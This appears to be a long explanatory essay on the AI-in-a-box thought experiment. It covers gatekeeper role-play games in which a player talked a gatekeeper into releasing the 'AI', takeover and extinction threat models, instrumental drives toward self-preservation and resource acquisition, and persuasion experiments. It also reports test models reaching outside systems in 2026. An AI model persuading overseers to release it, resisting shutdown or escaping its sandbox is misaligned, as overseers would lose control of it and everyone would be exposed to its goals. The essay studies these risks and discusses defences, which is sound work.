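# The AI-in-a-box thought experiment: escape, and whether a misaligned AI would destroy humanity or ignore it

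## The scenario and the three questions in it

The AI-in-a-box thought experiment imagines a very capable artificial intelligence running on a sealed computer with no network connection or robot arms. It can affect the outside world only by exchanging messages with a person at a terminal, who can let it out. Writers on the subject call the system a *boxed AI* and the person a *gatekeeper*. The outcome depends on what the gatekeeper decides after talking to the AI.

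A developer who does not know whether a new AI system is safe could keep it confined, question it, and release it only once satisfied. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, has one speaker propose this in an imaginary dialogue on a 2002 web page. A second speaker replies that no amount of security on the box would help, because "Humans are not secure" and a mind that thinks faster and better than a person would find a way to make that person want to open it. The first speaker cannot imagine what an AI could type that would have this effect, since a person can always just say no.

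The channel is the weak point, but a developer cannot simply remove it, because people want the AI for its answers. An AI that could send nothing out would be safe but useless. An answer changes the world as soon as somebody acts on it, so a gatekeeper who never opens the door but builds a machine from the AI's blueprint may still have let it out. *Escape* is therefore best defined broadly, as any way a system comes to act outside the limits its operators set. It may break through a technical barrier or persuade somebody to open one.

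### Could it, would it, and what then?

Discussions of the AI-in-a-box thought experiment tend to conflate three questions: whether the AI could get out, whether it would have any reason to, and what it would do to the people outside once it was free.

The three questions call for different evidence. Whether an AI could escape depends on computer security and on how easily people can be persuaded. Whether it would have a reason to escape depends on the goals its design or training gave it. What happens to people afterwards depends on what those goals require and on whether people are in the way. A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the others. An AI might be able to escape any box but have no goal that escaping would serve, or it might have every reason to escape but be unable to. It might also escape and pursue goals that don't involve people.

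*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in the magazine The Argument, similarly breaks down the best-known recent statement of the danger, the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book is about *superintelligence*, a hypothetical system far better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. The review identifies three explicit premises: a superintelligence could destroy humanity if it wanted to, it would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect, and all existing plans to prevent this will fail. Boxing is one of those plans, so a box that held would make the third premise false and defeat the argument, even if the first two were true.

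### Goals, and two theses about them

In this literature, an agent is any system that picks the actions most likely to bring about some goal, and saying that it "wants" something need mean no more than that. A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an *instrumental goal* is something it wants only because it helps to achieve something else. For example, hardly anyone cares about a tax return itself, but people file one because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of things they do care about. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses this example in *The Superintelligent Will* to warn against reading human urges into the behaviour of machines, since people file taxes without feeling a drive to do so.

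Bostrom argues for two theses in his paper. The first, the *orthogonality thesis*, holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. An extremely intelligent AI could care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or about computing decimals of pi for ever. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that could rewrite itself and strongly wanted to be unintelligent would not stay intelligent for long. He also allows that there may be moral truths that any fully rational being would grasp and act on, but replies that a system could plan very well and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to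 build.

The *instrumental convergence thesis* concerns what such different agents would have in common. In Bostrom's wording, certain instrumental values are convergent because attaining them would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and "many intelligent agents" are therefore likely to pursue them. (The formal statement has "many"; the sentence that introduces it has "almost any", which is a good deal stronger.)

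The paper names five of these values: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming smarter, improving one's technology, and acquiring resources. An agent whose goal lies in the future is more likely to reach it if the agent still exists and still has that goal. Better thinking and better tools help with most tasks, and an agent with mature technology can turn matter and energy into computers, defences or nearly anything else. Even an agent with a modest goal, such as making 32 paperclips, could keep using resources to check and recheck that it had really made 32, as long as checking didn't require giving up anything it valued. Bostrom notes that an agent that can't gather resources easily may not find it worth the effort, and that rivals with similar powers complicate the reasoning in ways that are not yet fully understood.

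The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had reached much the same conclusion a few years earlier. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) describes tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted" in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, is a robot that plays chess. The robot can't play if somebody turns it off, so almost anything that keeps it running serves its goal. More energy and computers would improve its chess, and nothing in the goal counts against hurting whoever has them now. Omohundro also doubts that barriers would work. If a developer tries to stop a system from altering its own code, and altering the code would serve its goal, the barrier becomes another problem for it to solve. The same reasoning applies to the walls of a box.

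If the convergence thesis holds for a particular boxed AI, that AI has a reason to leave, because outside the box it could get more computers and energy, and no one would be in a position to switch it off. Whether it would succeed is a separate question. The thesis also explains why people so readily assume that an escaped AI would do harm, since some of the resources it would escape to get are ones that people need to live.

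### Five outcomes for humanity

Suppose that a *misaligned* AI does get out, that is, one with goals or behaviour that its developers did not intend and would reject. Broadly, five things could happen to the people outside:

1. *Deliberate killing.* The AI kills people because their deaths help it, or because it wants them dead.
2. *Death as a side effect.* The AI has no interest in killing anybody but puts the land, energy or air that people depend on to other uses.
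3. *Survival without power.* People live on, and AI systems decide everything of importance.
4. *Trade.* People and AI systems each have something the other wants, and both sides keep their bargains.
5. *Being left alone.* The AI goes elsewhere, or has no use for anything that people need.

An AI could have reasons to kill people without hating them. Bostrom's pi-calculating AI would in many situations have reason to remove threats to itself, and a footnote adds: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, an undated essay from an AI safety organisation, adds that killing large numbers of people might make an AI's seizure of power more likely to succeed, or help it hold on to power afterwards. The essay also describes as possible but unlikely that an AI would actively want people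 dead, or altered beyond recognition, because humans figured so heavily in its training.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect humanity to die as a side effect of what AI does. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page from the online supplement to their book, they write that a rush to smarter-than-human AI would most likely end with the AI using up the Earth for some purpose of its own and wiping out humanity in the process. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AI systems do not care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". This outcome requires only an *indifferent agent*, one whose final goals give no weight, for or against, to what happens to humans. Despite their book's title, Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim certainty. They compare the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink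 poison, even though a doctor might just conceivably save him.

They dismiss the gentler outcomes. *Resources for Chapter 5*, from the same supplement, lists questions that the book takes up, including whether humans would still be useful as trading partners and why an AI with a whole universe to expand into would not leave us alone. Their general answer is that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and that an AI is unlikely to care about us even slightly. Bostrom has a different worry about trade. Circumstances might well make cooperation with people the best way to compute more digits of pi, but the cooperation would last only as long as the circumstances did. As for being left alone, he pictures a superintelligence without rivals spreading in all directions from its home planet, so the Earth would be affected first. There is sharp disagreement about how much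 the AI would lose by sparing it.

Extinction and disempowerment are different claims. *Disempowerment* is humanity's permanent loss of control over its future, whether or not anyone dies. Extinction entails disempowerment, but people could lose all control and still live for a very long time. If the convergence thesis is right, an AI has reason to gather power and resources. Concluding that everyone would die requires a further premise, such as that keeping people alive would interfere with the AI's goals more than it was willing to accept.

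The Redwood essay puts the chance of human extinction, given an AI takeover, at around 25%. It defines *takeover* as misaligned AI systems seizing effectively all power, excluding power they acquire through deals with humans that they largely honour. Extinction means that every human is dead within 300 years because of the takeover. The essay also guesses that about half of the people alive at the time of a takeover would die. This is an expected share, which assumes that about 35% of people die in the 75% of cases without extinction, giving 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or roughly a half. Most of the extinction risk, some 15 percentage points, comes from industrial expansion that kills people as a side effect. The seizure of power itself adds about 5 points, and an active wish to kill adds about 4.

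Redwood Research calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, so the numbers are not measurements. They still show that someone can regard takeover as a disaster and think humanity would more likely than not survive it in some form. According to the essay, even without extinction, people would lose their power and the future would probably be much worse.

Survival could itself be grim. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) called extinction one possibility but added that it "may not be the scariest". He pointed to the different ways people relate to animals, and imagined minds of human ability serving as components of larger ones.

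### From 1993 to 2026

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, prepared that essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, and it contains an early argument against the box. It attributes the case for confinement to Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, who held that rules or physical walls would let people examine and use a superhuman machine's results safely. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. One day for the masters would be about 2,700 years for the prisoner, who would surely come up with some "helpful advice" that also happened to set the prisoner free. Vinge calls a human-like mind that is only faster "weak superhumanity", and finds it hard to say what a mind better in quality as well as speed would be like. The essay also argues against relying on built-in rules, because rules strict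 enough to be safe would make a machine less able, and competition would favour unrestricted machines.

Yudkowsky shifted the dispute from the machine's speed to the gatekeeper's resolve, and in March and July 2002 he played the AI in two games against human gatekeepers. Omohundro's paper, which he posted in November 2007 and published in February 2008, made the question of motive more prominent. Bostrom's 2012 paper stated the two theses in the form that most later writers use, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced them to general readers. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) gives its answer to the question about humanity's fate in its title.

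Nearly all of this writing was about machines that nobody had built yet. Developers now train and test real AI models in a *sandbox*, a restricted computing environment that serves as the box. In 2026, models under test reached real outside systems, and agents from OpenAI were among those that gained access to the internet. These models were far less capable than the superintelligence in the thought experiment, but the question of whether an AI system can act outside the limits its operators set is no longer hypothetical.

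## The gatekeeper games of 2002 and after

Yudkowsky offered to bet against the claim that a gatekeeper can always just say no. He would play the AI, the other person would play the gatekeeper, and they would talk for at least two hours in a private text chat. The gatekeeper could resolve to refuse as firmly and as far in advance as they liked. If the AI was still in its box at the end, Yudkowsky would pay $10.

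Nathan Russell took the bet in March 2002 and let Yudkowsky out. David McFadzean knew of that result but didn't think it proved anything, and he played in July for $20. He let Yudkowsky out too. In *AI-Box Experiments*, Yudkowsky (2002) announced the two games to a mailing list on 6 July. Two days later he added that the game with McFadzean had taken about four hours. A gatekeeper had to listen for at least two hours, and the AI could carry on for as long as the gatekeeper was willing to stay.

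A sceptic on the list asked what such a game could prove. Yudkowsky replied that people kept telling him they couldn't imagine anything that even a *transhuman* AI, one smarter than any person, could say to change their minds. He played the games for the narrow purpose of showing them that an argument they couldn't imagine might still persuade them.

### What the rules are for

Before the 2002 games, the players agreed only on secrecy and a two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky wrote the full rules afterwards to guide anyone who wanted to try the game. He reports that he had already followed the rules for the AI player in both games, and wishes he had thought of the rules for the gatekeeper before playing.

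The person playing the AI may not make real offers or threats. Within the story, the AI can promise the gatekeeper anything, but the player can't promise to hand over $100 after the game. The dispute is about what words on a screen can do, which a real bribe wouldn't test.

The gatekeeper must release the AI voluntarily. The AI player doesn't win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release, or by getting the gatekeeper to accept, within the story, a blueprint for a machine that a real AI could use to get loose. Accepting the blueprint would count as an escape under the broad definition, so in this respect the game is harder for the AI player than the real situation would be for an AI.

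The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the minimum time is up. They may not leave to listen to music, or arrange for the hardware to blow up as soon as the AI asks for its freedom. They also can't stall by demanding things that nobody could act out. If the gatekeeper asks for a cure for cancer, the AI player can simply say that the AI has provided one, and in the story it has. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the week is treated as already over. Without these rules, a gatekeeper could win by refusing to take part.

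Otherwise the gatekeeper may respond in any way, including by arguing, ignoring arguments, dropping out of character or typing "no" for two hours. The gatekeeper also settles any dispute about the rules and announces any release. Yudkowsky reasoned that the AI player therefore couldn't cheat without the gatekeeper's consent, and that getting this consent would itself show something.

Several rules leave the gatekeeper more exposed than a careful laboratory would. A single gatekeeper has sole authority to open the box and may not consult a committee or a friend. The AI player supplies the results of any test the gatekeeper runs, on the assumption that an advanced enough AI could fake them. The game also ignores ordinary security lapses, such as Yudkowsky's example of a night janitor with a phone. The models that left their test environments in 2026 did not need a gatekeeper to let them out.

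Finally, neither player may ever reveal more than the outcome unless both agree. When a member of the list asked to see the conversations, Yudkowsky refused, because readers would say the conversations wouldn't have convinced them. People who don't know what happened to the gatekeeper find it harder to conclude that it couldn't happen to them.

### Later games

Yudkowsky played three more times after people began offering him thousands of dollars to try. He suspected that these gatekeepers were curious rather than convinced that no AI could persuade them to let it out, but the money tempted him. He won the first game, lost the next two and stopped playing, saying that he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

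The fullest record of later games comes from Tuxedage, a user of the discussion forum LessWrong, who lost as the AI in January 2013 and swore never to play again. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* (Tuxedage, 2013) describes two more games he played about seven months later. As gatekeeper, he kept a user named Fjoelsvider in the box. As the AI, with $40 at stake, he got a user named SoundLogic to release him. Another user read the log and confirmed that both players had followed the rules. Tuxedage said at the time that, out of "many many" games, he knew of only two AI players who had won, Yudkowsky and himself, and then corrected this to three.

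The win brought many challengers, and Tuxedage took the two highest bidders. Each paid $300 to play and would have paid $750 in total if they had released him. *AI Box Experiment Update #3* (Tuxedage, 2013) reports that he lost both games, one after two and a half hours and the other after five. The games still shook his opponents. Beforehand, one had put his chance of losing at 2% and the other at under 1%, but afterwards they guessed that Tuxedage would beat an average person 80% and 90% of the time. Tuxedage wondered whether his one win as the AI had been luck, and whether people who had paid $300 for an experience were inclined to speak well of it. His final tally of three wins and three losses appears to include games he played as the gatekeeper as well as the AI.

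In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch (2024), a software engineer, describes losing a game that year to a housemate called Ra. They typed from separate rooms for about four hours, with no money at stake. Datawitch had thought defeat impossible, believing that a real superintelligence could get out of any box but that a person of roughly equal ability could not.

Some readers of the post were sure they would have held out, and offered to bet on it. One offered to stake between $10,000 and $100,000 against a tenth of that sum, and predicted that nobody would accept. Another offered similar odds.

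### What the games can prove

Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The reports above cover eleven games, five of which ended in release, but they can't establish a success rate because nobody knows how many other games people have played. Gatekeepers who win have little to write about, so their games may go unreported. One reader of Datawitch's post had won as gatekeeper without reporting it and suspected that others had done the same, and another recalled winning easily in about 2015.

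Secrecy makes matters worse, because outsiders have to take the players' word for what happened. Timwi (2011), in *About the AI-Box experiment*, objected that the AI player might threaten the gatekeeper's family or reputation. When others pointed out that the rules forbid this, Timwi replied that nobody can know what happened in a chat without seeing it. One commenter on the 2024 game made a milder objection, that a gatekeeper might agree to *say* they had released the AI, for a small payment or because they wanted people to take the danger seriously. The reported outcome would look the same as if the release were real.

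Letting a third party read the log is a partial remedy, and this happened in at least two of Tuxedage's games, one he won and one he lost. It makes outright fabrication less likely, although the readers came from the same small community as the players. Datawitch gives another reason for secrecy, having said many things in the game that Datawitch wouldn't want online, and thinks the conversation would have gone differently without the expectation of privacy.

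Self-selection is harder to fix. Yudkowsky would play only with people who advocated boxing and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded, which suited his aim of refuting that claim. But they were also interested enough in the question to spend an evening on it. Hal Finney, another member of the 2002 mailing list, asked how committed the gatekeepers had been and why they had wanted to keep the AI in. He proposed that third parties question each gatekeeper in public before the game. Yudkowsky liked the idea and said he would suggest it next time. Tuxedage conceded that his own opponents, unlike Yudkowsky's, had already accepted that they could lose to a real AI, so he wasn't sure he had changed anything.

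The objection that I find in almost every discussion of the games concerns stakes.

A gatekeeper in a game risks money and some pride, while a real one might be risking everyone's life. The results fit the idea that gatekeepers are harder to persuade when the stakes are higher. AI players won only one of the five games with hundreds of dollars or more at stake, and their other four wins came in games with $40 or less at stake. The gatekeeper who lost the high-stakes game later said that he hadn't cared about the money and had been curious about the method. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real reason to win. However, five games is a very small sample, and the higher stakes may also have attracted tougher opponents.

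Players reply that money distorts the game, because it gives the gatekeeper a reason to refuse even when convinced that a guard in the story ought to open the box. A real guard who was convinced of that would have no such reason, and might gain from the AI's release. Players also argue that the game favours the gatekeeper, who has to resist an ordinary person for a few hours, while a real guard would face something far more capable, day after day.

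The second reply has some force, but only in one direction. If a person can persuade a gatekeeper, a much more capable AI in the same position presumably could too, but a person's failure shows very little about what the AI could do. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the wins, and it is useful only to the extent that a player at home resembles a guard who believes in the danger. One commenter on the 2024 game suggested prisons as a better comparison, since inmates talk to their guards all day and hardly any of them talk their way out.

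If the reports are honest, the games show that someone who has firmly decided to refuse can still be persuaded to let the AI out, but not that a superintelligence would usually succeed or that a well-run laboratory would fail to contain it.

### Measured persuasion

Since 2025, researchers have run randomized experiments with thousands of people to measure how much conversation with AI changes their views. In the largest of these studies, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Those who talked with leading models shifted roughly 9 to 12 points more than a control group. When the researchers followed up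 with some participants a month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

In the same study, a tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a gain of only about 1.6 points in persuasiveness. Differences in later training mattered more, and two versions of GPT-4o differed by about 3 points. If the trend with computing power continued, scale alone would not produce an irresistibly persuasive system any time soon. But the trend is based on models available by May 2025, and far more capable systems might not follow it.

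Those participants had nothing to lose by changing their minds, but the quiz takers in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) earned money for correct answers. The researchers recruited 1,242 people, some to take a quiz of ten two-choice questions and others to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer they argued for. Quiz takers went along with Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.5% of the time and with human persuaders 59.9% of the time. When the persuader argued for a wrong answer, the figures were 45.7% and 35.4%.

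People make mistakes without any help, so the fairer comparison is with quiz takers who worked alone. They got 70.2% of the answers right, against 55.1% for those Claude was misleading. Claude's lead was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about one point per question. A second model, DeepSeek v3, did not differ significantly from the human persuaders overall, although it was better at misleading people.

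*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined earlier studies and found no general advantage for AI over humans. The standardised difference was 0.02, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The number of studies was small, and results depended heavily on the model, the subject and the form of the conversation.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models against stronger human opponents and gave a clearer answer. The paper reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, AI models and people tried to change participants' views on British policy, again measured on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers offered prizes of up to £1,000 to the best human persuaders in the three more skilled groups below.

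| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

None of the individual laypeople or debaters had an estimated effect above the AI average, and 43 debaters who returned after eight hours of coaching did not improve significantly. But the AI's lead over them disappeared when the researchers limited it to a debater's typing speed and message length. Speed was the advantage Vinge gave his imaginary prisoner. A laboratory could slow down a boxed AI in the same way, but it would get fewer answers.

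In the fourth experiment, which measured behavior, participants talked to an AI or a professional fundraiser and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the fundraisers by about 7 pence.

Most of the persuasive effect wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect an effect from human persuaders. They also could not detect any effect on donations about four and a half months after that experiment.

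### From a changed opinion to an open box

Shifting someone's view by 13 points on a 100-point scale is much less than persuading them to release a system they believe could kill people. The participants in the 2026 experiments were strangers to their persuaders, had volunteered to chat, and didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Nobody had told them to resist, and they could lose at most £1 by making a mistake. A gatekeeper knows they are talking to an AI and always has reason to distrust it. Distrust does seem to help people resist persuasion. Liu and colleagues found that when quiz takers stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they afterwards went along with Claude 60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%.

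The effect fades, but a gatekeeper who has second thoughts may be unable to put a released AI back in the box. SoundLogic, the gatekeeper who let Tuxedage out in 2013, no longer stood by the decision after thinking it over. A compulsory delay between deciding to open the box and opening it would give gatekeepers time to change their minds. The games can't test this defence because, under Yudkowsky's rules, players need only a line of text to represent a week of reflection.

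A gatekeeper who is unlikely to release the AI in any one conversation may still release it over many. Suppose the chance is one in a thousand per conversation, and each conversation is independent of the others. Over a thousand conversations, the chance of at least one release is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Real conversations with the same gatekeeper would not be independent, since practice might make the gatekeeper harder to persuade, or repeated attempts might wear them down.

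Requiring several people to agree greatly lowers the calculated chance of release. If three guards must all give way in the same round, and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so, the chance of release is one in a billion per round and about one in a million over a thousand rounds. The assumption of independence is again the weak point, because the same AI would be talking to all three guards and they would be talking to one another. Yudkowsky's page lists a committee of gatekeepers among the variants worth trying, but in all eleven games the AI player had only one person to convince.

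## "That Alien Message": how much a fast mind could work out from inside

In the gatekeeper games, the person playing the AI thought no faster than the gatekeeper and knew roughly as much about the world. A real boxed AI might think far faster than its gatekeeper and know far less. *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008) is a short story that puts humans in the AI's position, held by captors who think much more slowly than they do.

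### A message one bit at a time

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 on our scale and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, stars begin to change brightness, one per second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. The changes look evenly timed only from Earth. People record each change as a bit, 0 or 1, and most of the planet's scientists set to work on the sequence.

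The bits fall into groups of 32, and after 512 groups the sequence starts roughly repeating itself, like the rows of a picture. But neighbouring groups are more alike within a row than between rows, which would be unexpected in an ordinary flat picture. The message ends after 256 rows, or 4,194,304 bits. It has taken seven weeks to arrive and would fill half a megabyte, about as much as a small photograph.

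After years of analysis, researchers have two leading theories. One is that the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, where three dimensions behave differently from the other two. The other is that it encodes a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to a fixed rule. To guard against theories that fit only with hindsight, the researchers show the first 32 rows to brilliant students who have never seen the data and check how well the students' models predict the remaining 224.

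A second grid arrives ten years later. Its first 128 bits fit small movements in the five-dimensional space and look nothing like what the automaton theories predicted. The third grid, after another ten years, gives information about accelerations and forces a major revision of the physics. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as expected.

The people eventually conclude that their universe is a simulation on somebody else's computer, and that their captors, who send the grids, are slow and not very bright. They escape before the captors suspect anything. Half a billion years pass for the people during three of the captors' days, a ratio of about 60 billion to one, so the ten years of study between two grids last about five thousandths of a second for the captors.

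### Two separate claims

One of the story's two claims is that thinking faster makes up for having less time. Vinge had argued this in 1993 with his example of a prisoner whose masters think a million times more slowly.

Vinge did not think that speed could make up for every limitation. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of "doggy living", and suggested that someone might have to rewire it first. He also guessed that a mind that was merely fast would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, although three weeks outside would be about 57,000 years for the mind.

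Yudkowsky also claims that a very good reasoner needs very little data. His best-known example is a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam. He writes that by the third frame it would be seriously considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. Acceleration takes at least three frames to show, since two positions give a speed and a third shows whether the speed is changing. He adds that it might even guess the theory from the first frame if it could also see how a blade of grass bends.

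Yudkowsky accepts the objection that a finite amount of data can support only a finite amount of inference. He notes that a single bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, that repeated data add nothing, and that a bit gives no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. But twenty well-chosen bits can single out one possibility in a million, and 4,194,304 bits could in principle single out one of so many possibilities that their number is more than a million digits long.

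Yudkowsky's standard of comparison is *Solomonoff induction*, an idealised method of inference that treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the data. Shorter programs start with more weight, and programs that predict the data badly lose it. No real machine can carry this out in full, partly because no general procedure can tell which programs will ever finish running. He would bet that even a superintelligence will never come close to this standard, but says he doesn't trust his ability to say what a superintelligence can't do.

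### Many theories fit a few frames

The most detailed reply to the apple example is *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) by titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name. titotal accepts that an AI could learn a great deal from the first few frames. If the apple turned slightly between frames, the AI might work out that it was looking at a solid object in three dimensions, and with a third frame it could get the idea of acceleration. Each further frame soon adds little, because frame 2,001 is largely predictable from the first 2,000. In Yudkowsky's story, too, the fourth grid adds little to the third.

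The larger difficulty is that the frames don't show what causes the acceleration. In Newton's theory, masses attract each other, but two apples in the video fall side by side without visibly approaching each other. Two apples of 0.1 kg half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, several billion times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze on an apple. That force would move each apple little more than a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal gives roughly a tenth of that distance because of an arithmetic error, which doesn't affect the argument.)

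Simpler explanations also fit what the camera shows. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. To prefer Newton's explanation, an AI would have to suppose that something out of view was some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in view. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, but he needed heavy lead balls, a delicate balance and an enclosure that kept out draughts.

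General relativity is further out of reach. Early evidence for it included a discrepancy of about a hundredth of a degree per century in the orbit of Mercury, and a bending of starlight near the sun by about a two-thousandth of a degree. For an apple near the ground, its predictions differ from Newton's by roughly one part in a billion, or about a nanometre in a fall of one metre, while a webcam pixel might cover a millimetre.

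More frames of the same kind would not help, as probability theory shows. When a reasoner compares two theories, the odds after seeing the data equal the odds before, multiplied by the ratio of the data's probability under the first theory to its probability under the second. If both theories predict the same pixels, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same, however many pixels arrive. The reasoner can then choose only by its starting preference for simple theories, which favours Newton's theory or something cruder.

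titotal makes the point with a trick. The article shows the reader an apple and some grass, then reveals that both pictures are computer-generated, made with software that contains neither theory of gravity. Anyone who deduced general relativity from them would have deduced something false about the world that produced them.

A defender of Yudkowsky can reply that the basic laws of physics might take less than a kilobyte to write down, while a few images contain megabytes. But the AI has to explain the whole picture, including the camera, the apple and the planet it is falling towards. That takes far more information than the laws do, so a theory with odd laws and a simpler setting might do better overall.

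The two writers also address somewhat different questions. Yudkowsky says only that the AI would be considering the theory, and an AI that lists simple mathematical theories might well include it. titotal asks whether the AI would have enough reason to believe the theory for it to be useful. titotal has the better argument on that question, but concedes that no real AI would have as little data as the one in the example. Developers train today's models on vast amounts of human writing, so the models start with knowledge of general relativity and the experiments that support it.

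The gaps in a boxed AI's knowledge are more likely to be particular facts, such as who else is in the building or whether the gatekeeper's questions are a test. Some of these facts may leave traces in the conversation. If a fact leaves none, Yudkowsky's own rule about zero correlation implies that the AI could not discover it even by thinking for a thousand years.

### When the laws are known but the sums are too big

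An AI that knows the laws of physics still has to calculate with them. In principle, much of chemistry follows from the Schrödinger equation, which describes how electrons behave in atoms and molecules. But electrons repel one another, so nobody can calculate exactly what one is doing without accounting for all the others.

Suppose a chemist divides space coarsely into 1,000 positions, ten in each of three directions. Describing the state of one electron then takes 1,000 numbers. Two electrons take a million, one for each pair of positions, and every further electron multiplies the total by 1,000. A sodium atom and a chlorine atom, the smallest unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them and would need 10^84 numbers, about 10,000 times the number of atoms in the observable universe.

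Speed hardly helps against growth of this kind. A computer with a million times the capacity could handle two more electrons.

Scientists therefore use approximations. The computing time for some common ones grows with the third or fourth power of the number of electrons, which is far better but still steep. The table below is based on assumed times for 100 electrons on the same supercomputer, with one minute for a fast method and 100 minutes for a more accurate one.

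| Electrons | Cheap method (third power) | More accurate method (fourth power) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

These computing requirements apply to particular methods, and an AI might find better methods or not need an exact answer. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, avoids the exact calculation by using patterns learned from known proteins, including shapes that laboratories had already measured. The computation needed for an exact answer may therefore not be a firm barrier, though a shortcut like this can depend heavily on existing measurements.

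### Pinball and the price of an extra digit

In a *chaotic* system, tiny differences at the start grow exponentially, so two almost identical starts soon lead to quite different outcomes. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, written for the research group AI Impacts, worked out how many bounces of a ball anyone could predict in a simple case. The ball moves without friction among three round posts, each 2 cm in radius and at least 5 cm from the next.

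Suppose the ball's path is uncertain by a small sideways distance *d*. Because the post is curved, paths *d* apart strike it at slightly different angles, and the angle between them after the bounce is at least 2*d*/*R*, where *R* is the radius of the post. When the ball reaches the next post, a distance *L* away, the paths are at least 2*Ld*/*R* apart. With *R* = 2 cm and *L* = 5 cm, every bounce multiplies the uncertainty by at least five.

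If somebody could place the ball to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the uncertainty in its position after 12 bounces would be 5^12 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a post, so nobody could predict whether the ball would hit the next one. Placing the ball more precisely would not help, because quantum mechanics would then make its speed less certain.

Each extra decimal digit of precision lets a player predict only about 1.4 more bounces, since 5^1.43 is roughly 10. A player who can place the ball to a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. A superintelligence with equipment a million times more precise could predict about twelve. The geometry is simple enough for a schoolchild, so extra intelligence would not extend the prediction.

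AI Impacts concludes that there are some things no intelligence could predict well, although the statistics of a chaotic system may be predictable even when its exact course is not. For example, weather forecasters can't say whether it will rain on a given day next July, but they know roughly how much rain usually falls that month.

*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence*, an undated LessWrong post, replies that if chaos were enough to stop a superintelligence from outwitting humanity, it would also stop humans from making plans that work, yet humans make such plans in the same chaotic world. The argument from chaos would succeed only if people had already found nearly all the regularity there is to find, and nobody has shown that. The post adds that a planner can sometimes control a system it can't predict. For example, a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, swings chaotically,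 but rapid vibration can hold it upright.

Heninger similarly observes that skilled players of real pinball catch the ball on a flipper and aim for ramps that return it, which keeps it away from the chaotic part of the table. A superintelligence could likewise choose plans that don't depend on the weather three weeks ahead.

The same distinction applies to the person at the terminal. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) finds both chaotic and orderly processes in people at every scale, and rejects the strong claim that human behaviour is altogether unpredictable. A boxed AI probably couldn't predict the exact words of a conversation next month. It might still predict that a tired gatekeeper with a sick child would want to hear about a cure, and persuasion depends more on that kind of prediction.

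### Waiting for the world

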